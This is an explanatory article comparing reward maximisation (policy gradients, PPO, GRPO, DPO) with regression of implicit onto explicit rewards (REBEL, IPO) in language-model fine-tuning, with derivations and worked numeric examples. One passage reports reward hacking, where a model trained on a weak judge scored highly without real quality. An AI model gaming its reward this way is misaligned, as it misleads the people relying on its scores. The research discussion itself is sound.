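# Regressing implicit reward onto explicit reward versus maximising reward in language model training

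## The objective and the implicit reward that both families share

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a bad answer as readily as a good one. Developers then train it to make better responses more likely, using scores, or rewards, from people, other models or automatic checkers. One family of methods raises the model's expected reward. The other computes a reward from the model's own probabilities and fits it to the scores, usually by squared error. In their standard forms, both families start from the same objective and aim at the same solution.

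### Policies, preferences and rewards

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is the complete text it produces. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes). In reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, a policy is a probability distribution over actions. Here each response is an action, and pi(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

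Training also needs a fixed reference policy, pi_ref, for comparison. This is usually the model as it stood when reward training began, but it can also be a recent checkpoint. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme, used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, in which each round of training takes the previous round's policy as its reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses whichever checkpoint generated the data. The algebra is the same in all these cases.

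The explicit reward r(x,y) is a score for a response. An automatic checker can score answers to mathematics problems, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the simplest version, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such checker exists for summaries or advice, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and the better one marked.

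Turning pairs into numbers requires an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigma(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where sigma(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. A reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers choose its parameters so that these probabilities match the recorded preferences as closely as possible.

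The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions. The comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences can also run in cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Annotators also differ, and pairwise comparisons alone do not reveal which hidden types of annotator produced them. An explicit reward learned from preference data is therefore an approximation even before any policy trains on it.

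### The penalised objective and its optimum

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why maximising expected reward alone is a flawed objective for a language model. The objective has no term for variety, so the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or on a few responses if they tie. Better exploration would not prevent this, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

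The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(pi) = E_pi[ r(x,y) ] − beta KL(pi || pi_ref).

Here E_pi is the average over responses sampled from pi, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under pi of log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The positive coefficient beta sets how strongly J penalises departures from the reference. Training maximises the average of J over prompts. Korbak and colleagues trace the objective to 2017 work on "conservative fine-tuning". Maximising it later became the standard second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after fitting a reward model.

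Some recent methods that train on automatically checked answers drop the penalty to let the policy move further. The optimum then becomes degenerate again, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. Keeping the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but it does not correct the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on a weak judge model's scores, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and also with no penalty. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed much the same reward hacking (high scores without the quality they should measure) at every weight.

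The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Writing out the divergence puts both terms under one average:

J(pi) = E_pi[ r(x,y) − beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) ]

= −beta E_pi[ log( pi(y|x) / ( pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) ) ) ].

The inner denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses. It is never negative, but it does not add up to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, the normalising constant (physicists and many machine-learning papers say "partition function"). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy,

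pi_opt(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(pi) = beta log Z(x) − beta KL(pi || pi_opt).

The first term does not depend on pi. The second is never positive and is zero only when pi equals pi_opt. So pi_opt, the KL-regularised optimum, is the unique maximiser of the objective, and the maximum value is beta log Z(x). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes through the same argument in smaller steps.

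This last form of the objective shows that every other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly beta times its divergence from pi_opt. When the penalty has real weight, maximising J therefore means matching a distribution, because the only way to increase J is to reduce that divergence. The literature often treats the two as alternatives. *FlowRL* (2025), for example, contrasts matching a reward distribution with maximising reward, and argues that maximising reward neglects valid but less frequent lines of reasoning. That is a fair description of training with no penalty or a very weak one.

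In this formula, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes this as tilting the reference towards high reward. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with pi_ref as the prior and exp(r/beta) as the evidence. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models give every token some probability, so a strict zero does not occur in practice, but a very small reference probability has nearly the same effect.

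Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
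| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it scores 0.7 on the objective. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.609, so it scores 0.391, which is worse than not training. The optimum has an expected reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, so it scores 1.027, which equals log Z, as the derivation implies.

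Lowering beta to 0.5 sharpens the optimum to about 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. Raising it to 5 gives 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, which is close to the reference. Reward and beta affect the optimum only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026). A value of beta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

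### Reading a reward off the probabilities

So far the argument has run from a reward to a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the reverse direction. Taking logarithms in the formula for pi_opt and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = beta log( pi_opt(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x).

The reward of a response is thus beta times the change in its log-probability from pi_ref to pi_opt, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Replacing pi_opt with any policy pi and dropping the constant gives that policy's implicit reward, beta log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)). The name fits because every policy is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. Multiplying pi_ref by the exponential of the log-ratio returns pi exactly, with a normalising constant of one.

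In the three-response example, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, which are the explicit rewards 0, 1 and 2 with log Z subtracted from each. The shift is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same Bradley–Terry preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that each set of rewards equivalent in this way contains exactly one that some policy can express as an implicit reward.

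An implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how large it is. With beta at 5, response A has the lowest implicit reward of the three but is still the most likely answer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes through a graph. The better route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle (a closed tour that visits every vertex once) and the worse one was not. On unseen graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct tour higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the same model did not generate a single correct tour. This is possible because, according to their theory, correct answers can lead incorrect ones by delta in implicit reward while their total probability grows by a factor of at most exp(delta/beta). If delta/beta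 is 2, that factor is about 7.4, so correct answers that began with a total probability of one in a billion would remain very unlikely.

The same study compares the two kinds of reward model more broadly. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit kind uses an extra output layer, while the implicit kind uses the log-probability of the response. Even so, the implicit kind often ranked new responses less accurately, especially when they were paraphrased or translated, because it relied more on the specific tokens. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, it did about as well as the explicit kind or better. The two rewards are algebraically interchangeable at the optimum, but this does not guarantee that a trained network will extend both to new text in the same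 way.

Averaging the log-ratio equation under pi_opt, then subtracting its average under pi_ref, cancels the constant and gives the optimum's gain in expected reward: beta times the sum of KL(pi_opt || pi_ref) and KL(pi_ref || pi_opt). In the example this is 0.323 + 0.327, which matches the rise from 0.7 to 1.350. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the largest reward gain possible within a given KL budget and measure how close actual methods come to it. On safety and summarisation tasks, sampling several responses and keeping the best came close to the limit. Standard training algorithms fell well short, so the optimum is better understood as a shared target than as a description of the models that training produces.

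### Why the normalising constant is out of reach, and when it cancels

The constant Z(x) was easy to compute for three responses, but for a language model it is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) would require a reward for each one.

Z(x) can be estimated by sampling, because it is the average of exp(r(x,y)/beta) over responses from the reference policy, but the exponential makes the estimate depend heavily on high-reward responses that a small sample can miss. In the example with beta set to 0.25, exp(r(x,y)/beta) is 1 for A, about 55 for B and about 2,981 for C, and the true average is about 613. Four samples have a 41% chance of missing C, in which case the estimate cannot exceed 55. On the reward scale, this puts beta log Z at 1 or less instead of 1.60. Xu and colleagues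 find in practice that estimates of Z(x) from a limited number of responses become unreliable when the regularisation is weak, and that fitting a policy to them can lead to pathological updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, the only unknown is the reference policy's success rate p, since Z(x) is then 1 − p + p exp(1/beta). But p may be tiny on hard problems, and a few samples will not measure it well.

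Two responses to the same prompt remove the constant entirely. It is the same for both, so it disappears when one equation is subtracted from the other:

r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = beta log( pi_opt(y1|x) / pi_ref(y1|x) ) − beta log( pi_opt(y2|x) / pi_ref(y2|x) ).

The right-hand side is the margin, the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, and it contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. For C and A in the example, with beta back at 1, the margin is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, which equals the difference in their explicit rewards. Since the Bradley–Terry model also depends only on differences, the margin can replace the reward difference in it, so a policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Z(x) does not cancel for a single response, so any method that uses one response at a time has to deal with it in some other way.

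### Where the families divide

At the optimum C leads A by 2. A training method can either keep widening this lead until something else stops it, or fit the lead to 2, counting a lead of 3 as an error just like a lead of 1. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between enlarging the difference in implicit reward and minimising its distance from a difference that an explicit reward model supplies. Reward maximisation, which includes policy gradients and the classification of preference pairs, pushes expected reward or a margin upwards and relies on the penalty, or on the end of training, to stop it. Reward regression fits implicit rewards or their differences to finite values that come from the explicit rewards, usually through a squared error.

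## Maximising expected reward and classifying preference pairs

Methods that maximise reward differ in the data they need. Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Classification methods use preference pairs instead of scores, and train the model until its implicit reward ranks the preferred response in each pair higher.

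### Policy gradients with and without the penalty

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum over all responses of pi(y|x) r(x,y). Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of this sum, the direction in which it rises fastest. The sum itself is too large to compute, but the gradient of pi(y|x) equals pi(y|x) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

grad E_pi[ r(x,y) ] = E_pi[ r(x,y) grad log pi(y|x) ].

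The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. This estimator, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to that response's reward.

Including the KL penalty changes only the weight:

grad J(pi) = E_pi[ ( r(x,y) − beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) ) grad log pi(y|x) ].

The log-ratio also depends on the parameters, but differentiating it adds nothing to the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of grad log pi(y|x) under pi is zero. The weight is therefore the explicit reward minus the implicit reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the KL-shaped reward.

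In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and beta at 1, training starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. At the KL-regularised optimum, the weights for A, B and C all equal 1.027 (0 + 1.027, 1 + 0.027 and 2 − 0.973). Equal weights cancel on average, so the gradient is zero and training stops.

Without the penalty, the weights at that policy are still 0, 1 and 2, and the gradient keeps moving probability towards C. The only optimum puts all the probability on C. Raheja and Pochhi call this outcome preference collapse, since a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer ignores minority preferences. This is less of a problem for methods that train on automatically checked answers without a penalty, because every correct response gets the same reward, so any mixture of correct responses is optimal.

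### Baselines, group weights and clipping

Gradient estimates from a few samples vary a lot. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the variance and leaves the average gradient unchanged, again because grad log pi(y|x) averages to zero. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, draws k responses per prompt and uses the mean KL-shaped reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each response. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

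Suppose four samples from the reference policy turn out to be A, A, B and C.

| Response | Reward | RLOO weight | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

Lambert points out that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it, as GRPO does, only multiplies every weight by (k − 1)/k, which is three quarters here. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the weights then no longer depend on the absolute size of the reward gaps. If every reward in the table were ten times larger, the GRPO weights would stay the same.

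The division also changes how much each prompt influences training. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight samples, a correct response has a weight of 2.65 if it is the only one and 1 if it is one of four. Without the division, the weights would be 0.875 and 0.5. Prompts on which success or failure is rare therefore gain influence, and prompts on which all eight responses score the same contribute nothing. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, interprets the normalisation as reward shaping that keeps the gradient signal reliable when rewards are sparse.

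GRPO also differs in making the KL penalty a separate term in the loss. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the penalty adds beta (pi_ref/pi − 1) to each token's weight, where REINFORCE with a KL-shaped reward would add beta log(pi_ref/pi). The two are almost equal while the policy stays near the reference, but their optima differ. Averaged over the model's own samples, the GRPO term is the gradient of a penalty on KL(pi_ref || pi), the divergence in the opposite direction. If we treat each response in the example as one token and leave out the division by the standard deviation, the optimum becomes 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566 instead of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The difference is modest, but it means that GRPO with a penalty is not strictly an algorithm for finding the KL-regularised optimum.

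Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than either method and was long the standard choice for RLHF. It treats every token as a separate action. An extra network, the critic, helps to estimate each token's advantage A, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from pi_old, the version that generated the batch. To keep the drift small, it works with the probability ratio f = pi/pi_old for each token and maximises

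min( f A, clip(f, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) A ),

where clip cuts f off at the two limits. With epsilon at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more likely than under pi_old, and the gradient is then zero. With a negative advantage, the same happens once the token is 20% less likely. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still correct it.

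Clipping limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves over many batches, because each batch uses a new pi_old. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a language model hardly needs PPO's clipping and critic, since pretraining has already put most of the probability on a few sensible tokens. PPO may have to load four models at once: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Reward was also highest when the advantage estimates relied least on the critic's predictions for unfinished responses. A plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on dialogue and summarisation, with Llama and Pythia models. Their training was close to on-policy, where clipping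 matters least, so the result is weak evidence about runs that reuse old samples heavily.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy as if it were a Bradley–Terry reward model, with no sampling during training. Let y_w be the preferred response in a pair and y_l the rejected one. A reward model minimises −log sigma(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), the negative log-probability of the recorded preference. DPO puts the margin in place of the reward difference:

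m = beta log( pi(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x) ) − beta log( pi(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x) ),

L_DPO = −log sigma(m).

This is ordinary binary classification with a logistic loss, where the margin m is the classifier's score. Tang, Guo and colleagues show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) that other classification losses give other methods. For example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) gives the core of the SLiC method.

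The gradient of the DPO loss is

grad L_DPO = −beta sigma(−m) ( grad log pi(y_w|x) − grad log pi(y_l|x) ).

Each step therefore pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with a weight of sigma(−m) that depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. But it never reaches zero, and as long as all the labels for a pair agree, a larger margin always means a lower loss.

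### When the margin has a limit

Labels for the same pair need not agree. Suppose people prefer y1 to y2 with probability q, and let m be the margin of y1 over y2. The average loss is then

−q log sigma(m) − (1 − q) log sigma(−m),

and its derivative with respect to m is sigma(m) − q. The loss is lowest where sigma(m) = q, that is, at m = log(q/(1 − q)). Below that margin the majority labels dominate, and above it the minority labels do.

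For C against A in the example, the true reward difference is 2, so under Bradley–Terry people prefer C with probability 0.881, and the margin that minimises the loss is also 2. For B against A and for C against B, the probability is 0.731 and the best margin is 1. The KL-regularised optimum has these margins, so it minimises the loss on all three pairs. No other policy does, because the margins fix the ratios between the policy's probabilities, which must sum to one.

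The argument holds for any number of responses. DPO's optimum on unlimited data is the KL-regularised optimum if preferences follow Bradley–Terry with the true rewards, the data cover all pairs, and the model can represent the solution. The logistic loss does not by itself make the margin diverge, but each of these three conditions can fail.

Human preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a test based on the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that one response is preferred to another. If preferences come from scores, as Bradley–Terry assumes, the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses, so a non-zero sum means that no scores fit. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.731 each. Both log-odds are 1, so A should beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the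 time. If people are instead evenly split between A and C, no policy can match all three comparisons, however large the model. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO settles on a compromise with finite margins that matches none of the true preferences: A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 58% and A beats C 65%.

Finite data cause a more severe failure. If q is 1, then log(q/(1 − q)) is infinite and the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. This can happen even when the true q is below 1, because the observed q is 1 whenever the labels are unanimous. Ten people who each prefer C to A with probability 0.881 will all choose C 28% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note that real datasets usually have one or a few labels for each pair, while the models have billions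 of parameters. They prove that when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, the optimal margin of every pair is infinite for any positive beta.

Beta then no longer restrains the policy. In the penalised objective, a beta of 5 left A as the most likely of the three answers. If DPO trains on unanimous labels for all three pairs, the optimum is 0, 0, 1 at every beta, the same policy that reward maximisation reaches without a penalty. Fisch and colleagues conclude that beta can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but cannot change the solution itself. Sun and colleagues make the same point by describing DPO as regression of the margin onto a target of infinity. Soft labels, which set q below 1 by hand, make the target finite.

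An explicit reward model trains on the same labels with the same logistic loss, so its reward differences could also grow without limit. In practice, developers can regularise the reward model separately, so that the KL penalty is weighed against finite rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an earlier argument that removing the learned reward function also removes an important source of regularisation. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation.

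When all the labels for a pair agree, the margin still depends on the shape of the loss. A hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so the margin stops growing there, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows. An infinite margin therefore requires both unanimous labels and a loss that keeps falling. Real training sets are less extreme than the theorem assumes, because similar prompts share parameters, and conflicting labels on similar pairs can hold a margin down much as conflicting labels on one pair would. How much this limits the margin depends on how thoroughly the model can memorise its training pairs.

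In most DPO runs, the number of passes over the data therefore determines the final margin. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) respond by borrowing clipping from PPO. They multiply the implicit rewards in the DPO margin by clipped ratios of the current policy to a recent snapshot. On three preference datasets, with GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they report similar or better preference accuracy than DPO and much less KL growth over repeated passes. They acknowledge that the implicit rewards can still grow without bound, because clipping restricts only the change per step. Their full objective also has an explicit KL penalty.

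### Why both probabilities can fall

An infinite margin is more troubling because the preferred response may not become more probable. The DPO loss depends on a pair only through the margin, and adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observed that such a loss controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not their individual values, so the optimal policy is almost never unique.

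In the example, suppose the data compare only C and A, with labels that agree perfectly with Bradley–Terry. The best margin is 2, which makes C 2.96 times as likely as A. The KL-regularised optimum satisfies this, but so does a policy that answers A 1% of the time, C 3% and B 96%. This second policy also minimises the DPO loss, even though it lowers the probability of the preferred response, C, from 0.2 to 0.03. On the penalised objective, it scores about zero, compared with 0.7 for the untrained reference and 1.027 for the optimum.

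If the labels for C and A are unanimous, the range is even wider. Fisch and colleagues show that a policy is then optimal whenever it gives rejected responses no probability and preferred ones any probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to text that never appeared in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar construction with an unseen third response to prove that the KL divergence from the reference can be unbounded even under a squared loss, which gives the margin a finite target but does not determine where the remaining probability goes.

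Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, named this problem likelihood underdetermination and traced it to a particular part of the loss. Since log sigma(m) − log sigma(−m) = m, the average loss for one pair splits into

−(q − 1/2) m + (1/2) ( −log sigma(m) − log sigma(−m) ).

The first term uses the labels and favours whichever response wins more than half the time. The second ignores the labels and is smallest when the margin is zero, so it acts as a regulariser that pulls the policy towards the reference. If the regulariser covered pairs from the entire space of responses, only the reference policy would minimise it, and a common shift in the probabilities of the labelled responses would create margins between them and all the others. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only for labelled pairs, so it does not penalise this shift.

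Guo and colleagues prove that restoring the full regulariser removes the ambiguity. At the optimum, if one exists, the probability of every unlabelled response changes by the same factor. The factor is larger for responses that win more than half their comparisons and smaller for those that lose more than half. The full regulariser is as intractable as the normalising constant, so their method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

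When Pythia-6.9B was trained on a dialogue dataset using DPO with beta at 0.1, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell sharply as training went on. Under PRO, both stayed roughly level. With Mistral-7B and the best beta for each method, the version of PRO for preference pairs scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while DPO scored 19.2. Their results were close on AlpacaEval 2, a comparison of general answers, where PRO scored 20.2% and DPO 18.4% after a correction for length, and 19.6% and 19.8% without it. PRO's gain is clearest where DPO's outputs had drifted furthest, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

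Underdetermination explains why both probabilities can fall, but not why they do. A common shift leaves the loss unchanged, so both could equally rise. Guo and colleagues suggest forgetting as one cause. The labelled responses start out far more likely than random text, so imprecise updates tend to lower their probabilities, and nothing in the loss raises them again once the margin is wide.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a more exact account. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Under very small DPO steps, the rate of change is

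for log pi(y_w|x): beta sigma(−m) ( |g_w|² − g_w · g_l ),

for log pi(y_l|x): beta sigma(−m) ( g_w · g_l − |g_l|² ).

The product g_w · g_l measures how much a parameter change that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other. Chen and colleagues find that it is typically positive, as expected for two answers to the same question. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then also lowers that of the preferred one, and this effect outweighs the direct push upward on the preferred response whenever g_w · g_l exceeds |g_w|². If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7, the brackets come to −0.4 and −2.6, so both responses lose probability while the margin grows.

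When each response has its own parameter, as in the three-response example, a DPO step on a single pair always raises the probability of the preferred response. That probability can fall when responses share parameters. Chen and colleagues counter this by rescaling the two halves of the gradient so that the push on the rejected response no longer outweighs the push on the preferred one, and they report better results in several settings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies that attribute the fall to pairs whose two responses are very similar, which is consistent with this explanation.

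Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, in which the KL penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. If t is the ratio pi/pi_ref for one response, that response adds pi_ref times t log t to the penalty. This term is negative for t below 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. The negative terms can never outweigh the positive ones in a sum over all responses, but they can in a sum over the dataset alone, so the second objective favours cutting the probability of every response in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the optimum leaves each response in the dataset with at most 37% of its reference probability.

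They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four passes. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries whose probability fell during the first pass kept falling in each of the other three. DPO's win rate against the untrained model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. Its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, and only 4.21% of the preferred summaries that fell in probability during the first pass kept falling. But DPO was slightly ahead on most measures after one pass, so the harm in this experiment appeared with repeated passes.

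A preferred response should sometimes lose probability. In the example, B beats A 73% of the time, yet the KL-regularised optimum lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.292, and to 0.163 when beta is 0.5, because C is better still. A preferred response can also stay above its starting probability while the rejected one collapses. *ACPO* (2026) tracked a DPO run on a model that handles images and text. The implicit reward of the preferred responses rose early and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected ones fell to −25. Almost all of the margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected responses, but the preferred ones were still more likely than under the reference model.

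It matters which responses receive the lost probability. A policy-gradient method samples from the current model, so a bad response that becomes common will soon appear in a batch and receive a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this check because it doesn't sample new responses during training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several reports that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses are correct in these areas, so probability that leaves a correct answer will mostly go to wrong ones.

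## Regressing reward differences within pairs and groups

A preference label records which of two responses is better but not by how much, so DPO has no finite target margin when the labels agree. Explicit rewards provide one, and a loss that compares two or more responses to the same prompt can use these rewards without computing the normalising constant Z(x).

### The squared loss for a pair

At the KL-regularised optimum, the explicit reward of every response equals its implicit reward plus beta log Z(x). For any other policy, the two sides of this equation differ for some responses. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build a training method on the squared gap between them. They subtract the equation for a second response, which removes Z(x), and square what is left:

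L = ( m − d )², with d = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2),

where m is the margin of y1 over y2, as before. The loss needs only two rewards and four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference.

In the three-response example with beta at 1, every margin is zero before training. The target for C against A is 2, so the residual is 2 and the loss is 4. The residual and the loss are both 1 for B against A and for C against B. All three losses are zero at the KL-regularised optimum. If a policy overshoots to a margin of 3 for C over A, its loss on that pair is 1, the same as at a margin of 1.

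The gradient is

grad L = −2 beta ( d − m ) ( grad log pi(y1|x) − grad log pi(y2|x) ).

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the DPO gradient with d − m in place of sigma(−m). For C against A, the weight d − m starts at 2, falls to zero when the margin reaches 2, and turns negative beyond that, which pushes C back down. DPO's weight on a unanimous pair shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive.

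The order of the two responses doesn't matter, because swapping them reverses the signs of both m and d. The loss therefore needs no label for the winner, and it can use ties, which DPO cannot use. If two correct answers have equal rewards, their target is zero, so training should leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

Fisch and colleagues arrived at the same loss independently and call their method distilled DPO. They first fit a reward model to the preference data, then train the policy on a fixed set of pairs with a fixed reference. Developers can score all the responses once, in parallel, before training starts, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is the KL-regularised optimum for any positive beta, as long as the rewards are finite. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it requires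 the data to cover every pair of responses to every prompt.

No real dataset comes close to that, and on a smaller set of pairs the squared loss has the same underdetermination as DPO.

### IPO and the constant target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a finite target without the cost of a reward model. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the same labelled pairs as DPO and minimises

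L_IPO = ( m/beta − 1/(2 beta) )²,

where m is the margin of the preferred response. Dividing m by beta gives the plain difference in log-ratios. Multiplying the whole loss by beta² turns it into (m − 1/2)², so IPO is a regression of every margin onto one half.

The constant follows from the objective that IPO maximises, which is the penalised objective with each response's reward replaced by its win rate. The win rate is the probability that people prefer the response to one drawn from mu, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The optimum is then proportional to pi_ref(y|x) exp(win rate/beta). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot overwhelm the KL penalty as an infinite reward can.

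At this optimum, the difference in log-ratios between two responses, m/beta, equals the difference in their win rates divided by beta. The win rates are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can replace them. The target for m/beta is 1/beta if the first response won and 0 if it lost. When the pairs come from mu, the average loss has the same minimum as a regression on the true win rates. Each label is used twice, once in each order of the pair, so its loss is (m/beta − 1/beta)² + (m/beta)², which is lowest when m/beta is 1/(2 beta).

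When people disagree, the target shrinks. If they prefer y1 to y2 with probability p, a fraction p of the labels put the target for the log-ratio difference at 1/(2 beta) and the rest put it at −1/(2 beta). The average loss on that pair is lowest at

(2p − 1)/(2 beta).

For C against A in the example, p is 0.881, so the best value is 0.381 when beta is 1. If p rises to 1, the best value rises only to 0.5, whereas DPO's best margin rises from 2 to infinity.

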